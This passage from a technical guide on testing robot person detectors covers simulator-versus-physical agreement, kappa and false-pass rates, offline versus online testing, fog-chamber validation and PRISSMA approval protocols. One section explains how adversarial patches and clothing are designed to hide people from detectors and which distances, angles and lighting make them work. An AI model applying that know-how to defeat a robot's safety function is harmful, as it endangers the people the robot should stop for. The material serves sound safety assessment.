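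The 28 false passes are more serious. Sohail and colleagues suggest that differences between the simulator and reality, such as sensor noise, friction or lighting, may explain them. The shape of the track is another likely cause. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns. A robot that drifts slightly may recover on a straight but leave the track in a bend. The team use this explanation for the real robot's earlier failures, but it could also account for many of the false passes.

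The definition of failure also differed. In the simulator, the robot failed when its centre was too far from the middle of the track. The real robot failed only when both front wheels had crossed the tape and the camera could no longer see the line. So, strictly speaking, the study doesn't compare virtual and physical results under the same conditions. Rebuilding the U-shaped track in Gazebo and repeating the 60 perturbations would show how many false passes remain.

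### Agreement, false passes and kappa

The simplest measure of congruence is overall agreement, the share of comparisons with the same outcome:

(58 + 31) / 120 = 0.74

For a manufacturer who wants to rely on a virtual pass, the more relevant number is how often such a pass turns out to be wrong. The simulated robot stayed on the track in 59 comparisons, and the real one left it in 28 of these, so the false-pass rate is 28/59, or 47%. (Dividing by the 86 real failures instead gives 33%, the share of real failures that the simulator missed. Both figures are correct, so a report has to state which one it gives.)

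If the 59 comparisons were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-pass rate would be 59%. But they come from only about 30 perturbations. Counting each perturbation once gives roughly 14 false passes out of 30 and raises the upper bound to 63%. This bound also assumes that the team drew the perturbations at random from those that passed in simulation.

Running the simulator twice may not have helped much. The team mention 27 perturbations that caused failures in both environments, which is too few to produce 58 matching failures. The numbers fit if these 27 failed in both simulator runs and another four failed in one of the two. In that case, 26 or 27 perturbations passed twice in simulation, and 12 of them still took the real robot off the track. Requiring two virtual passes would leave the false-pass rate at about 45%.

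Some agreement arises by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The simulated robot failed in 61 of the 120 comparisons and the real one in 86. If the outcomes were unrelated, both would fail in 61/120 × 86/120 = 36.4% of comparisons and both would pass in 59/120 × 34/120 = 13.9%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.504, and κ = (0.742 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) = 0.48. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

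Kappa is particularly useful when failures are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tester compares 1,000 conditions. The robot passes both the virtual and physical tests in 950, fails both in 10, and fails only the virtual test in 10. The remaining 30 are false passes, where it fails only the physical test. The two tests agree in 96% of conditions, yet the virtual test missed 30 of the 40 real failures. A simulator that always reported a pass would also agree with the physical test in 96% of conditions, but its kappa would be 0, compared with 0.32 for the tester's simulator.

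Neither kappa nor overall agreement distinguishes false passes from unnecessary virtual failures. If the LeoRover study had found 3 false passes and 28 unnecessary virtual failures, both values would be unchanged, although the simulator would be much safer to rely on. A robot's test report should therefore always give the false-pass rate separately.

### From the selected 60 to all 600

Half of the selected perturbations had failed in simulation, compared with about 70% of all 600. Failures are therefore under-represented in the sample, and its overall agreement doesn't apply to the full set. To correct this, a tester can weight the two rows of the table by their true shares:

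overall agreement = 0.70 × 58/61 + 0.30 × 31/59 = 0.82

| | Selected 60 | All 600, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated failures | 51% | 70% |
| Overall agreement | 74% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Real failures missed by the simulator | 33% | 18% |
| False-pass rate among simulated passes | 47% | 47% |

The false-pass rate stays the same because it is calculated only from perturbations that passed in simulation, whatever their share of the sample. The share of real failures that the simulator missed falls considerably, because the full set contains more perturbations that failed in both environments. Overall agreement could easily mislead a buyer comparing two simulators if one tester had selected more simulated failures than the other.

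The estimate for all 600 is rough, partly because the 70% is a median over searches and may differ from the mean. Sohail and colleagues also selected perturbations by failure time and number of pixels, so these subgroups need weights too. For example, if most of the perturbations that passed in simulation had few altered pixels, the ten with many altered pixels would count for too much. The published counts don't show how the false passes were distributed.

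Even with perfect weights, the result would describe what an adversarial search found, so it couldn't give the share of false passes in everyday use, which is needed for the strawberry robot's threshold.

### Graded results and rank correlation

A pass-or-fail result gives little information, so it is better to compare graded results where possible. Sohail and colleagues compared how long the simulated and real robots took to leave the track and found a Pearson correlation of 0.617. Perturbations that made the simulated robot leave the track quickly tended to do the same to the real one.

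The published p-value, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, is consistent with 58 independent pairs, but the team say they compared 27 perturbations. With 27 pairs, the p-value would be about 0.0006, and the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.31 and 0.81. Selecting especially fast and slow failures also tends to raise a correlation. The comparison excludes false passes because a simulated robot that stays on the track has no failure time.

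Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. If the tester only wants to know whether both tests put the conditions in the same order, Spearman's rank correlation is a better choice. The tester ranks the conditions by their virtual results and again by their physical results, and calculates the difference d between the two ranks of each condition. For n conditions without ties, the formula is:

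ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. The following example uses invented figures for a person detector's recall in five densities of fog.

| Fog | Virtual recall | Physical recall |
|---|---|---|
| Very thin | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Thin | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Dense | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Very dense | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Only thin and medium fog swap ranks, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.9. The simulator puts the conditions in almost the right order but overestimates recall in all of them. If the detector needs a recall of at least 0.8, it passes at three densities in simulation but at only one in physical tests, so two of the three simulated passes are false despite the high correlation.

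### Adjusting the threshold on physical runs

If the simulated scores rank the conditions roughly correctly but are too high, the tester can compensate with a stricter virtual threshold. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.92 removes both false passes. The detector then passes only in very thin fog, the only density at which it actually meets the requirement.

The tester chose the threshold of 0.92 to fit these five conditions, so it may be too low for a sixth. Checking it requires new physical runs that were not used to choose the threshold. Among the conditions that pass virtually at 0.92, the tester counts how many runs are false passes. If there are none in 59 independent runs, the false-pass rate is below 5% with 95% confidence.

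The new runs should involve different people, clothes, places and days, because more frames of the same worker would not be independent evidence. If the check fails and the tester raises the threshold again, the next check needs new runs, because the old ones helped to choose the new threshold.

Sohail and colleagues didn't adjust their threshold, but they could have, because their simulator measures the robot's distance from the middle of the track. For example, they could accept a perturbation as harmless only if the simulated robot stays within half of the permitted distance. They could choose this limit using 30 of the physical runs and check it on the other 30. Both simulator runs of a perturbation would have to go in the same group, because they share one physical result.

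However, only about 15 of the 30 check runs would involve perturbations that had passed in simulation, and fewer would pass the stricter limit. Even if none of those 15 runs were a false pass, the actual false-pass rate could be as high as 18%. A sample of 60 is enough to show that a simulator is unreliable, but showing that a corrected threshold is reliable would take many more runs.

Like the safety factor considered for the strawberry robot, a stricter threshold doesn't help if virtual and physical results are unrelated.

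### Scores and verdicts in published assurance cases

Some assurance firms and test bodies already publish parts of this chain. *Trustworthy AI adoption* (2026) describes independent assessments by HVM Catapult, a network of British industrial research centres. One assessment covered an inspection robot that people control with written commands through a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The robot's software scored 88% for responding correctly to valid commands, 81% for handling invalid ones safely, 65% for consistency and 17% for coping with unclear commands.

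The assessors rated the two higher scores "monitor" and the two lower ones "address", but their table gives no numerical limit between them. In a separate assessment of software that finds defects in woven material, a score of about 81% for locating defects was rated "address". These scores measure different things, so they don't need a common threshold. But without a stated limit for each test, a reader can't tell whether the assessors chose it before or after they saw the result.

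The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* lets buyers search for case studies by sector and type of technique. One entry, *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques* by the assurance company Advai, describes using adversarial tests to set limits on where an AI system may operate. Advai acknowledges that an organisation needs internal experts to match the failures found with the level of risk it will accept, which leaves the customer to do the hardest part of setting a threshold.

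Advai's *Assurance of Computer Vision AI in the Security Industry*, which is closer to person detection, describes tests of an object detector with camera noise, changes in lighting and rotation, and adversarial changes. For industrial robots, Simula's *Automating the safety testing of manufacturing robots* announces a project with ABB Robotics that will combine simulations with physical tests. The aim is to build certification into software development, so that testing continues as the software changes. For a retrained person detector, this testing would have to include rechecking the threshold on new physical runs.

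### Single frames or the whole robot

Sohail and colleagues searched for perturbations on single frames but judged them by what the whole robot did. Many virtual tests of person detectors check only the detector's output on frames, not the robot's behavior. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) examined how much this omission matters for three networks that steer a car.

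In the offline test, each network received a fixed sequence of images, and the team measured its average steering error. In the online test, the network steered a simulated car, and the team measured how far the car strayed from the middle of its lane. Both tests used the same 90 scenarios, which varied in road, weather and traffic. The rank correlation between the two results was below 0.5 for all three networks.

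To compare passes and failures, the team needed matching thresholds for online and offline tests. Online, they accepted a deviation of up to about 1 m. Offline, they accepted an average error of up to 2.5°, assuming a speed of 30 km/h and a driver's reaction time of 2.7 seconds. A car travels 22.5 m in that time, and if its direction is 2.5° off, it ends up about 1 m to the side.

| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed online only | Failed both |
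|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

Between 75% and 80% of the cases that passed the offline test failed the online test. The share depends on the thresholds. The offline threshold may be too lenient, because a car with a constant steering error keeps turning and strays faster than this calculation assumes. However, the team reports that halving the offline threshold doesn't change their conclusion.

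The results disagree mainly because small errors add up. In one scenario, the steering error was below 1° in every frame, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the middle of its lane. The average of absolute errors is the same whether the errors cancel out or all push the car the same way.

Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the offline test alone would be enough. They tested more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours of simulation, and used a program to derive rules from the results. None of the rules predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy. The rules also differed between networks, so a tester couldn't assume that rules derived for one network would apply to another.

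This is less of a problem for a person detector that triggers a stop. The robot carries on as planned until the detector first reports someone, so mistakes before then don't change the view, and recorded images can represent the situation fairly. Similarly, Ul Haq and colleagues consider offline tests sufficient for systems that only warn a driver. But once the robot slows down or steers around people, each detection affects the next image.

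The timing of misses matters even without this feedback. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) altered the list of vehicles that a simulated car's detector passed to its planner, the software that decides how to drive. They left the images unchanged and looked for the smallest errors that would make the car break a driving rule, for example by colliding with another vehicle.

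The search began by hiding one vehicle completely. If this caused a collision, the program shortened the hidden period to the minimum that still caused one. It then restored detections at random and slightly shifted the vehicle's reported position and direction, keeping only changes that improved the detection score and still led to a failure.

In one left turn across oncoming traffic, the search reduced the errors to one missed detection, against 389 correct ones, with an average position error of 6 cm. The car still collided, despite a detection score of 0.98 out of 1. Most of the errors found this way scored better than 99% of a real detector's results on a set of recorded road scenes. Sadeghi and colleagues also tried a score that penalises long gaps in detection, but the search found failures that scored high on it too.

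Sadeghi and colleagues had previously tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collision in any of the scenarios, but 100 samples can rule out only collision rates above about 3%. Small random changes usually made the errors found by the search harmless, so these errors may be very rare on real roads, and the researchers say that nobody can calculate how rare. They also did not look for camera images that would produce the errors. Still, the result shows that no threshold on a detection score can guarantee safe behaviour without some knowledge of how the rest of the robot reacts.

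A tester can use the same perturbations in frame-level and system-level tests. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, provide a program that alters recorded images or the camera images of a simulated car as it drives. They tried 32 kinds of perturbation at five strengths on two driver assistance systems, and every kind exposed failures in both kinds of test. They increased each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, and used the level just before that as its maximum strength.

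For a robot that stops for people, frame-level tests are a quick way to find the fog density or the patch of dirt at which the detector starts to miss someone. The tester can then run the whole simulated robot near that limit, with people approaching at different speeds and from different sides, and record how far from them it stops. The physical trial can measure the same distance, so the tester can compare the two results without estimating what stopping distance a recall of 0.9 implies.

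## Printed patterns that hide people from detectors

An adversarial patch is a pattern that makes a neural network give wrong answers when it appears in the camera's view. If someone wears a patch designed against a person detector, the detector may miss them. Unlike the noise in the LeoRover study, a printed patch moves with the wearer, and the attacker needs no access to the robot.

A computer program designs the pattern by testing variations of it on pictures of people and keeping those that lower the detector's confidence. The result tends to look like a garish abstract print, which people would notice at once.

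### From an image file to cloth

A pattern in an image file reaches the detector exactly as the program designed it. When the pattern is on cloth or paper, the printer can't reproduce every colour, folds distort the pattern, lamps tint it and viewing it at an angle makes it look narrower. Distance also makes it less effective. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) explains that neighbouring colours blend when a patch appears small in the camera image, which removes the fine detail that disrupts detection.

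In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) measured how much simulated tests of printed patches differ from physical ones. They attached patches to seven objects, including traffic signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photographs of each. They then made two virtual versions of every photograph from the same camera position. For the first, a flat overlay, software reshaped the pattern to match the viewing angle and pasted it onto the image. For the second, they attached the pattern to a 3D reconstruction of the scene. The table shows how often the patch fooled the network.

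| Views | Printed patch | Flat overlay | 3D reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |
| Closer than 1 m, at least 45° from the front | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| At least 3 m away, less than 15° from the front | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |

On average, the overlay overestimates the patch's success rate by only 6 points, but in close views from the side it predicts frequent success where the printed patch almost never works. At a distance it underestimates the patch's success, so the errors partly cancel out. The 3D version is far more accurate close up but overestimates the patch's success at a distance. The network in this test only had to name the object, and a person in a loose shirt is harder to reconstruct than a traffic sign.

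### Eleven models and simulated patches

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested eleven models with overlays. Three were closed-set detectors, which recognise a fixed list of object types, and three were open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a short text describes. The other five were compact vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image and can include the coordinates of a box in their answers.

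The test images came from two general photo collections (COCO and PASCAL VOC), a set of photographs of people in patterned T-shirts, and Waymo's street recordings. The team kept only images with exactly one person, because the vision-language models usually return one box. That left 777 of 5,000 COCO images, 674 of 8,333 from PASCAL VOC, 204 of 208 T-shirt photographs and 999 of 4,662 Waymo images. They also removed Waymo's night images. The results therefore don't cover crowds or street scenes at night.

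The team designed a separate patch for each model, with full knowledge of the network, using 1,324 images from the first three sources. They tested each patch on the other 331 images from those sources and on the Waymo images. Software placed the patch in the middle of the person, with sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's box. In a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, the patch covers an eighth of the area.

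A plain grey square of that size can also make a detector miss someone, simply by hiding part of them. Liang and colleagues exclude such cases with the conditional attack success rate (cASR):

cASR = people found with the grey square but missed with the patch / people found with the grey square

If a detector finds 90 of 100 people with the grey square and misses 45 of those 90 with the patch, the cASR is 50%. A person counts as found if the detector's box has an IoU of at least 0.5.

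On the 331 images, cASR ranged from 18.2% to 78.3% for the detectors and from 9.2% to 57.7% for the vision-language models, so replacing a detector with a vision-language model does not reliably protect against the attack. The ranking also depended on the images. The detector YOLO26s had a higher cASR than RT-DETRv2 on the 331 images (65.3% versus 61.9%) but a lower one on the Waymo street images (38.7% versus 80.4%).

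Like the relative scores for fog and blur, cASR can make a model look robust even if it misses many people. MiniCPM-V 4.6, a vision-language model, has a cASR of only 9.6% on Waymo, but it found the person in just 366 of the 999 images with the grey square. It found about 331 of those people with the patch, a third of all the people in the set. A robot's safety case needs the total number of misses, including those that the grey square causes, because a worker carrying a grey box also has to be safe.

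The team simulated the whole attack and printed no patches. "Physical" in the title describes the kind of attacker they have in mind. The only real printed patterns are on the T-shirts in the photographs, and other researchers designed those to fool older detectors. Nine of the eleven models found all 41 people in the T-shirt test images, and the other two missed one or two. So a pattern may stop working when a manufacturer changes the detector. But when the team added new patches to the same photographs, YOLO11s and YOLO26s no longer detected any of the people they had found with the grey square.

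### The threshold changes the ranking

Liang's team also varied the six detectors' confidence thresholds, testing the closed-set detectors up to 0.7 and the open-vocabulary ones, which usually run at lower thresholds, up to 0.4.

| Detector | cASR at 0.1 | cASR at the usual threshold | cASR at the highest threshold tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 67.2% | 78.3% (0.5) | 83.8% (0.7) |
| YOLO26s | 40.7% | 65.3% (0.5) | 67.9% (0.7) |
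| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7% | 61.9% (0.5) | 68.6% (0.7) |
| YOLO-World | 11.1% | 18.2% (0.3) | 23.1% (0.4) |
| GDINO-Tiny | 4.5% | 63.6% (0.3) | 81.2% (0.4) |
| GDINO-Base | 3.6% | 54.9% (0.3) | 77.4% (0.4) |

GDINO-Tiny resists its patch better than YOLO-World does at a confidence threshold of 0.1, but it is more than three times as vulnerable as YOLO-World at 0.3. YOLO26s and RT-DETRv2 also swap ranks at the highest threshold. In most images, GDINO-Tiny evidently still draws a box around the person, but the patch lowers its confidence below 0.4.

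Like a miss rate, a cASR is hard to interpret without its threshold, and a buyer needs the value at the threshold the robot will use. Running GDINO-Tiny at 0.1 may not solve the problem, because the evaluation counts a person as found if any reported box fits and does not report false alarms. At that threshold, a robot might often stop for objects such as coats and bins. A useful report would show misses and false alarms side by side for several thresholds.

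Vision-language models have no such threshold in this test, but the wording of the instruction can change the result in a similar way. With the same patch, MiniCPM-V 4.6 failed on 9.2% of images with its original instruction and on 42.7% with a paraphrase. A manufacturer would have to set the wording before the test, as with a threshold.

### No box or a box in the wrong place

Liang and colleagues sort the failures into three kinds. In an omission, the model draws no box; in a substitution, it draws one around the patch; and in a displacement, it draws one that fits neither the patch nor the person. They consider omissions the least dangerous because the rest of the system can detect that the model returned nothing.

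That is true if the system already knows that someone is there, for instance when a user asks a robot to hand a person a cup. For a robot that stops when it detects a person, the opposite is true. Missing a person gives the same empty result as an empty room, so the robot keeps going, whereas a badly placed box may still make it stop.

A misplaced box can also be dangerous. If the robot estimates distance from the height of the box, a box 50 pixels high around the patch makes a person 200 pixels tall seem four times as far away. Someone 2 m from the strawberry robot would appear to be 8 m away, outside the zone in which the robot must switch off its lamps.

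The mix of failures can change while the total stays nearly the same. GDINO-Tiny had a cASR of 63.6% on the 331 images and 62.1% on the Waymo streets, but omissions made up 49.4 points of the total on the images and only 8.8 on the streets. A robot that stops for any detected box would be much safer in the Waymo case, so testers should report omissions separately.

### Printed patterns in front of a camera

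In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), Schack, Petrovic and Saukh of Graz University of Technology ran an early controlled comparison of printed and digital patches. They printed a patch on ordinary paper and placed it in a fixed indoor scene with household objects and a picture of a person. This kind of patch is meant to suppress detections elsewhere in the image, so nobody has to wear it. The researchers varied the patch's size, angle and lighting, and made the same changes digitally.

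Tilting had similar effects on the printed and digital patches, but changes in light affected them differently. The printed patch stopped working when the image became overexposed, while the digital one worked at every brightness. Under coloured light, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40 with the printed patch and 0.14 with the digital one, even though the team had trained a small network to match the colours. A lower value means a stronger attack, so the digital test overstated the danger. The "64%" discrepancy in the paper's summary is the difference between these two values divided by 0.40. It comes from one scene and doesn't mean that the printed patch hid 64% fewer people.

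In *AdvReal*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested patterned tops and trousers. They first simulated the clothes on 3D human figures 1 to 4 m from the camera, then printed them and photographed people wearing them at 2, 3 and 4 m in good and poor light. They took 111 photographs per pattern, apparently about 37 at each distance. The table shows how often each pattern defeated the detector YOLOv5. In the table, AdvReal is the version of the team's own pattern designed against the older YOLOv2.

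| Pattern | Simulated | Good light, 2 m | Good light, 4 m | Poor light, 2 m | Poor light, 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 52% | 81% | 27% | 35% | 11% |
| AdvTshirt | 44% | 81% | 8% | 100% | 14% |
| NatPatch | 16% | 65% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| AdvTexture | 69% | 97% | 21% | 97% | 23% |
| T-SEA | 51% | 84% | 81% | 90% | 98% |
| AdvReal | 74% | 81% | 97% | 94% | 34% |

At 4 m in good light, the simulation exaggerated the effect of four of the six patterns, as researchers often warn digital tests do. At 2 m in good light, all six hid people better on real clothes than in the simulation. Underestimating the patterns is the more worrying error for a robot, because a detector can pass the simulated test and still miss real people at the distance where the robot has least time to stop. Since the error changes direction with distance, no single correction factor would fix it.

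Huang and colleagues conclude that distance has little effect on their pattern. Their figures don't fully support this, as in poor light the version in the table dropped from 94% at 2 m to 34% at 4 m. They found that patterns work best from the front and back. From the side, the camera sees less of the pattern, and the face, hands and feet stand out more.

Results from other trials agree only in part. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) used 540 frames from a phone camera and found that a printed patch became less effective with distance, with the detector's average precision rising from 60% to 85% between 0 and 9 m. The patch was also less effective in brighter light, whereas AdvPatch in Huang's trial was more effective in good light. "Good" and "poor" are evidently too vague to describe the lighting in such a test. The study also tested software that finds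 patches and removes them from the image. One program tended to mistake people for patches, which would be dangerous in a robot.

### Controls and consent

Huang's physical results include no ordinary clothes, so they don't show how many people YOLOv5 would have missed anyway. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) includes that comparison, with the same volunteers standing in the same positions in three kinds of clothing. Indoors, the adversarial clothes defeated the detector in 80.1% of images, clothes with a random pattern in 26.5% and ordinary clothes in 7.1%. Because the random pattern also defeated the detector more often than ordinary clothes did, only part of the adversarial clothes' effect can be credited to their design.

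A plain control can hide an object better than an adversarial patch. In *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020) tried to hide a vase from a detector with three printed patches and, as a control, a plain white paper square. They tested each in 20 combinations of distance, position and light, with 500 frames per combination. Compared with using no patch, the detection rate fell by an average of 54, 42 and 14 percentage points with the three patches and 24 with the white square. But when the vase was very close to the camera under an LED lamp, the detector found it in all 500 frames with the white square and in none of the 500 without a patch.

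In *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) reviewed seven papers on hats, clothes and glasses that fool cameras, and complained of poor controls, among other problems. Two papers had tested a single person, the largest sample was ten people, and one paper didn't give a number. None of the seven discussed consent procedures or approval by an ethics board. Researchers had often tested the attacks on themselves or their colleagues, then made broad claims about the real world.

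Albert and colleagues worried mainly about people who rely on such clothes to avoid surveillance and find that they don't work. With a robot, the danger is that the clothes may work when the wearer doesn't want them to. For example, someone who dresses to avoid street cameras may later walk past a delivery robot without thinking about its detector.

Practice has improved somewhat. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports ethics board approval and includes ordinary and random-pattern clothes as controls. But samples can still be tiny. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) averaged results from two actors, aged 22 to 28 and between 178 and 188 cm tall, so its results can't show whether the clothes would hide a child or a shorter adult.

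Bagley and colleagues avoid some of these problems by replacing the person with a life-size cardboard cut-out and the print with a screen. This lets them show every pattern in exactly the same place, with a blank screen and random noise as controls. They tested six cut-outs at 2 to 9 m and from several angles. The attack usually weakened with distance, but its effect also showed large, unexplained jumps. A flat screen also removes the folds and printing errors that weaken the attack on a real shirt, so this set-up is better for comparing patterns than for estimating how often they would succeed.

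The team also tried the patterns on detectors it hadn't designed them for. The patterns worked well on some of these in simulation, but in the physical test the results "were not good enough to be reported". If other researchers also leave out failed attacks, the published success rates are too high. A robot's manufacturer should report failed attacks, because they are evidence in the detector's favour.

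A sensible test for a robot would start with a fixed camera and no moving machine. Volunteers who have consented to the use of their images would each wear ordinary, random-pattern and adversarial clothes in the same positions. The volunteers should vary in height and build, and the report should give results for each person. Only dummies should wear the patterns in front of a moving robot, since the test checks whether the robot fails to stop.

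### Whether attacks belong in the safety score

The argument for including attacks is that a safety function should be judged by how it performs in the worst condition, which may be a printed pattern. It would be odd to call a detector robust because it works in fog if a printed shirt can stop it from detecting the wearer.

A weighted average is harder to apply to attacks because they have no natural frequency, so weather records and accident statistics cannot determine how much weight to give them. Suppose a detector scores 0.95 in ordinary conditions and 0.20 under attack, and needs 0.90 to pass. It passes with a score of 0.94 if attacks get 1% of the weight, but fails with 0.875 if they get 10%.

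A worst-condition score avoids the weights, but an attack made with full knowledge of the network will often determine the whole score. The declared operating domain sets a limit on fog, whereas an attacker can always try a larger or newer pattern. Under attack, YOLO11s at its usual threshold missed 78% of the people it had found with the grey square, so its score would hardly show whether it also fails in rain.

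The remedies also differ, because a robot can slow down in fog but not for a pattern it doesn't recognise. A second kind of sensor may help, but a thermal camera may not be enough, since the clothing in the visible-thermal trial evaded several detectors that combine visible and thermal images. A safety laser scanner should be much harder to fool with a print because it measures distance.

On balance, a separate result with its own pass mark seems better. It should include what the attacker knew, the size of the pattern, the detector's version and threshold, and the distances and angles at which the pattern worked. The manufacturer can then decide how much protection the site needs, since strangers can approach a robot in a park more easily than one in a fenced factory.

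Unlike patterns designed to fool detectors, ordinary bold prints have a natural frequency, because people wear them every day. If random patterns raise the miss rate of a robot's camera anywhere near as much as they did in the thermal trial, bold prints belong in the main safety score, next to fog and low light.

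## Checking the simulator itself, with fog chambers and test tracks

Many virtual tests create fog with a formula that makes a clear image paler. A detector's score in that fog is useful only if the detector reacts to real fog in much the same way, and checking this requires a camera and real water droplets. The French research programme PRISSMA (2021 to 2024) did this check while working out how authorities could approve automated road vehicles that use AI. Its work on pedestrian detection also applies to any other robot with a camera.

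### Which test goes where

In *Homologation tests protocols & strategy*, Regnier, Piperno and colleagues start the approval process with an audit of the manufacturer's safety work, which shows the vehicle's weak points and limits. Simulation then covers dangerous and complex scenarios, closed-track tests cover critical scenarios and those at the edge of the operating domain, and open-road drives come last. Components go on test benches. LNE, the French metrology laboratory, would examine a detector on its own, and UTAC, a vehicle testing company, the whole vehicle.

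The choice between simulating a scenario and running it on a track depends on how dangerous or expensive the physical test would be, whether the manufacturer supplies working models of its software, and how much time is available. A virtual test can take longer to prepare than a track test.

The manufacturer's models are the most awkward requirement. Without them, the approval body would have to run many physical tests to build a simplified model of the vehicle, which is work that simulation was meant to avoid.

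Regnier's team says adversarial search belongs in simulation because it approaches the system's limit step by step, which costs much less on a computer than on a track. They also expect manufacturers' networks to learn any fixed catalogue of critical scenarios, so the approval body could keep some randomised scenarios secret. A robot's assessor could do the same, since a detector could be trained on public test images such as ARRNet's.

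### Ten identical runs, then a yellow jacket

UTAC planned track tests for a Volkswagen Golf, an experimental Renault Zoe and a delivery robot. The scenarios come from Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme. In one, a child dummy crosses at 5 km/h from behind an obstruction, and in another, an adult dummy crosses at 8 km/h.

The testers run each scenario ten times under the same conditions to measure repeatability, then vary it to measure robustness. The child may run at 6 km/h, start at 3 km/h and speed up, carry a backpack or a stuffed toy, or wear a yellow jacket. In another variation, a strong light shines towards the vehicle. These variations are sensible because a neural network may depend on clothing or outline in ways nobody intended.

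The robustness results are hard to interpret without the repeatability runs. In an invented example, a vehicle starts to brake 11 to 12 m from the dummy in all ten ordinary runs, but at 8 m when the dummy wears the yellow jacket, so the jacket probably matters. If the ordinary runs ranged from 7 to 13 m, a single run at 8 m wouldn't show whether the jacket matters.

UTAC also planned unfamiliar scenarios, such as two dummies crossing from opposite sides, to check whether a vehicle copes only with the official tests. It planned to run each scenario only twice. A vehicle that passes both runs could still have a failure rate of up to 78%, so these runs can reveal a weakness but can hardly rule one out.

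PRISSMA's documents seem to differ on whether repetition is necessary. Regnier and colleagues call an AI system non-deterministic and say that testers can validate it only statistically. Arbaretier, Bohn and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluer et homologuer des systèmes de mobilité automatisés et autonomes*, the programme's white paper, assume that the software always gives the same answer to identical input. Both can be true. Even if the network processes identical images in the same way, a physical test never produces them, because the light changes and the dummy starts a few milliseconds late.

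### Three levels of agreement

A simulator can resemble reality in its images, in the detector's response to them, and in what the vehicle then does.

| Level | What the tester compares | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Real and virtual pictures of the same target | Relative error of lens distortion and of darkening towards the corners; noise; colour |
| Detector | The detector's output on real and virtual images | Precision, recall, area under the precision–recall curve |
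| Vehicle | The path and braking of the real and virtual vehicle | Distance left after stopping; average distance between the two paths |

In *Methodology, procedures and protocols for evaluation of applications and virtual test facilities*, Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues use test charts to check simulated images. They place a chart of dots in front of a real camera and a virtual copy in front of the virtual camera, then compare how much each lens bends the pattern. They compare noise and tonal range using a target on an evenly lit box, and colour using a chart of coloured squares. They compared distortion and corner darkening this way for three cameras.

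The charts check the virtual camera's lens and sensor, but not how realistically the simulator draws people. A pedestrian with waxy skin and stiff trousers may confuse the detector however accurate the lens is, so a virtual camera that does well with charts can still be useless for testing a person detector.

Conversely, simulated fog may look artificial beside a photograph of real fog, yet the detector may score almost the same on both. The simulator is then good enough for this detector, but perhaps not for its next version, which may rely on some detail that the simulator gets wrong.

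A simulator that matches physical tests of the detector may still mispredict how the vehicle moves. Stocco and colleagues' model car received statistically indistinguishable steering commands in simulation and in reality but took different paths. If a simulator leaves out 0.3 seconds of processing, a robot moving at 1 m/s will travel 0.3 m further before stopping in reality than in simulation, which is the entire clearance that ARRNet requires.

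Finally, the virtual and real robots may stop in the same place even if the simulator is inaccurate. If the virtual detector reacts too late but the virtual brakes are too strong, the two errors can cancel out at the tested speed, though probably not at others.

### A hundred pedestrians in a greenhouse

Cerema, a French public research body, owns the PAVIN platform in Clermont-Ferrand, which produces artificial fog and rain indoors. Part of the platform is a greenhouse that operators can open for daylight or close for night. In October 2022, Cerema's researchers set up an 18 m stretch as a street, with a parked car, a crossing, traffic signs and a picnic table.

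They filmed 100 pedestrians in clear air, medium fog and dense fog, by day and by night. Each pedestrian walked the same one-minute route twice under every condition, producing 1,200 videos, or about 20 hours of footage. The pedestrians wore summer or winter clothes and carried objects that break up the outline of a body, such as umbrellas, a snowboard and a potted plant.

The researchers define a pedestrian by clothes and accessories, and they used wigs to increase the number of women, so some of the 100 pedestrians are apparently the same people in different outfits. That is fine for testing the effect of clothes but less suitable for testing the effects of height and gait.

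In dense fog, the ordinary camera sometimes recorded no visible trace of a distant pedestrian. The researchers therefore located people with a thermal camera and transferred their positions to the ordinary images. If they had marked only the people visible in the fog, the hidden ones would not have been counted and the detector's recall would have looked much better.

### The fog formula

*Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* (2023) compares this artificial fog with fog that software adds to the clear images. Both have the same visibility, V, the distance at which the human eye can no longer make out the contrast of a black-and-white target. V is 23 m for the medium fog and 10 m for the dense fog.

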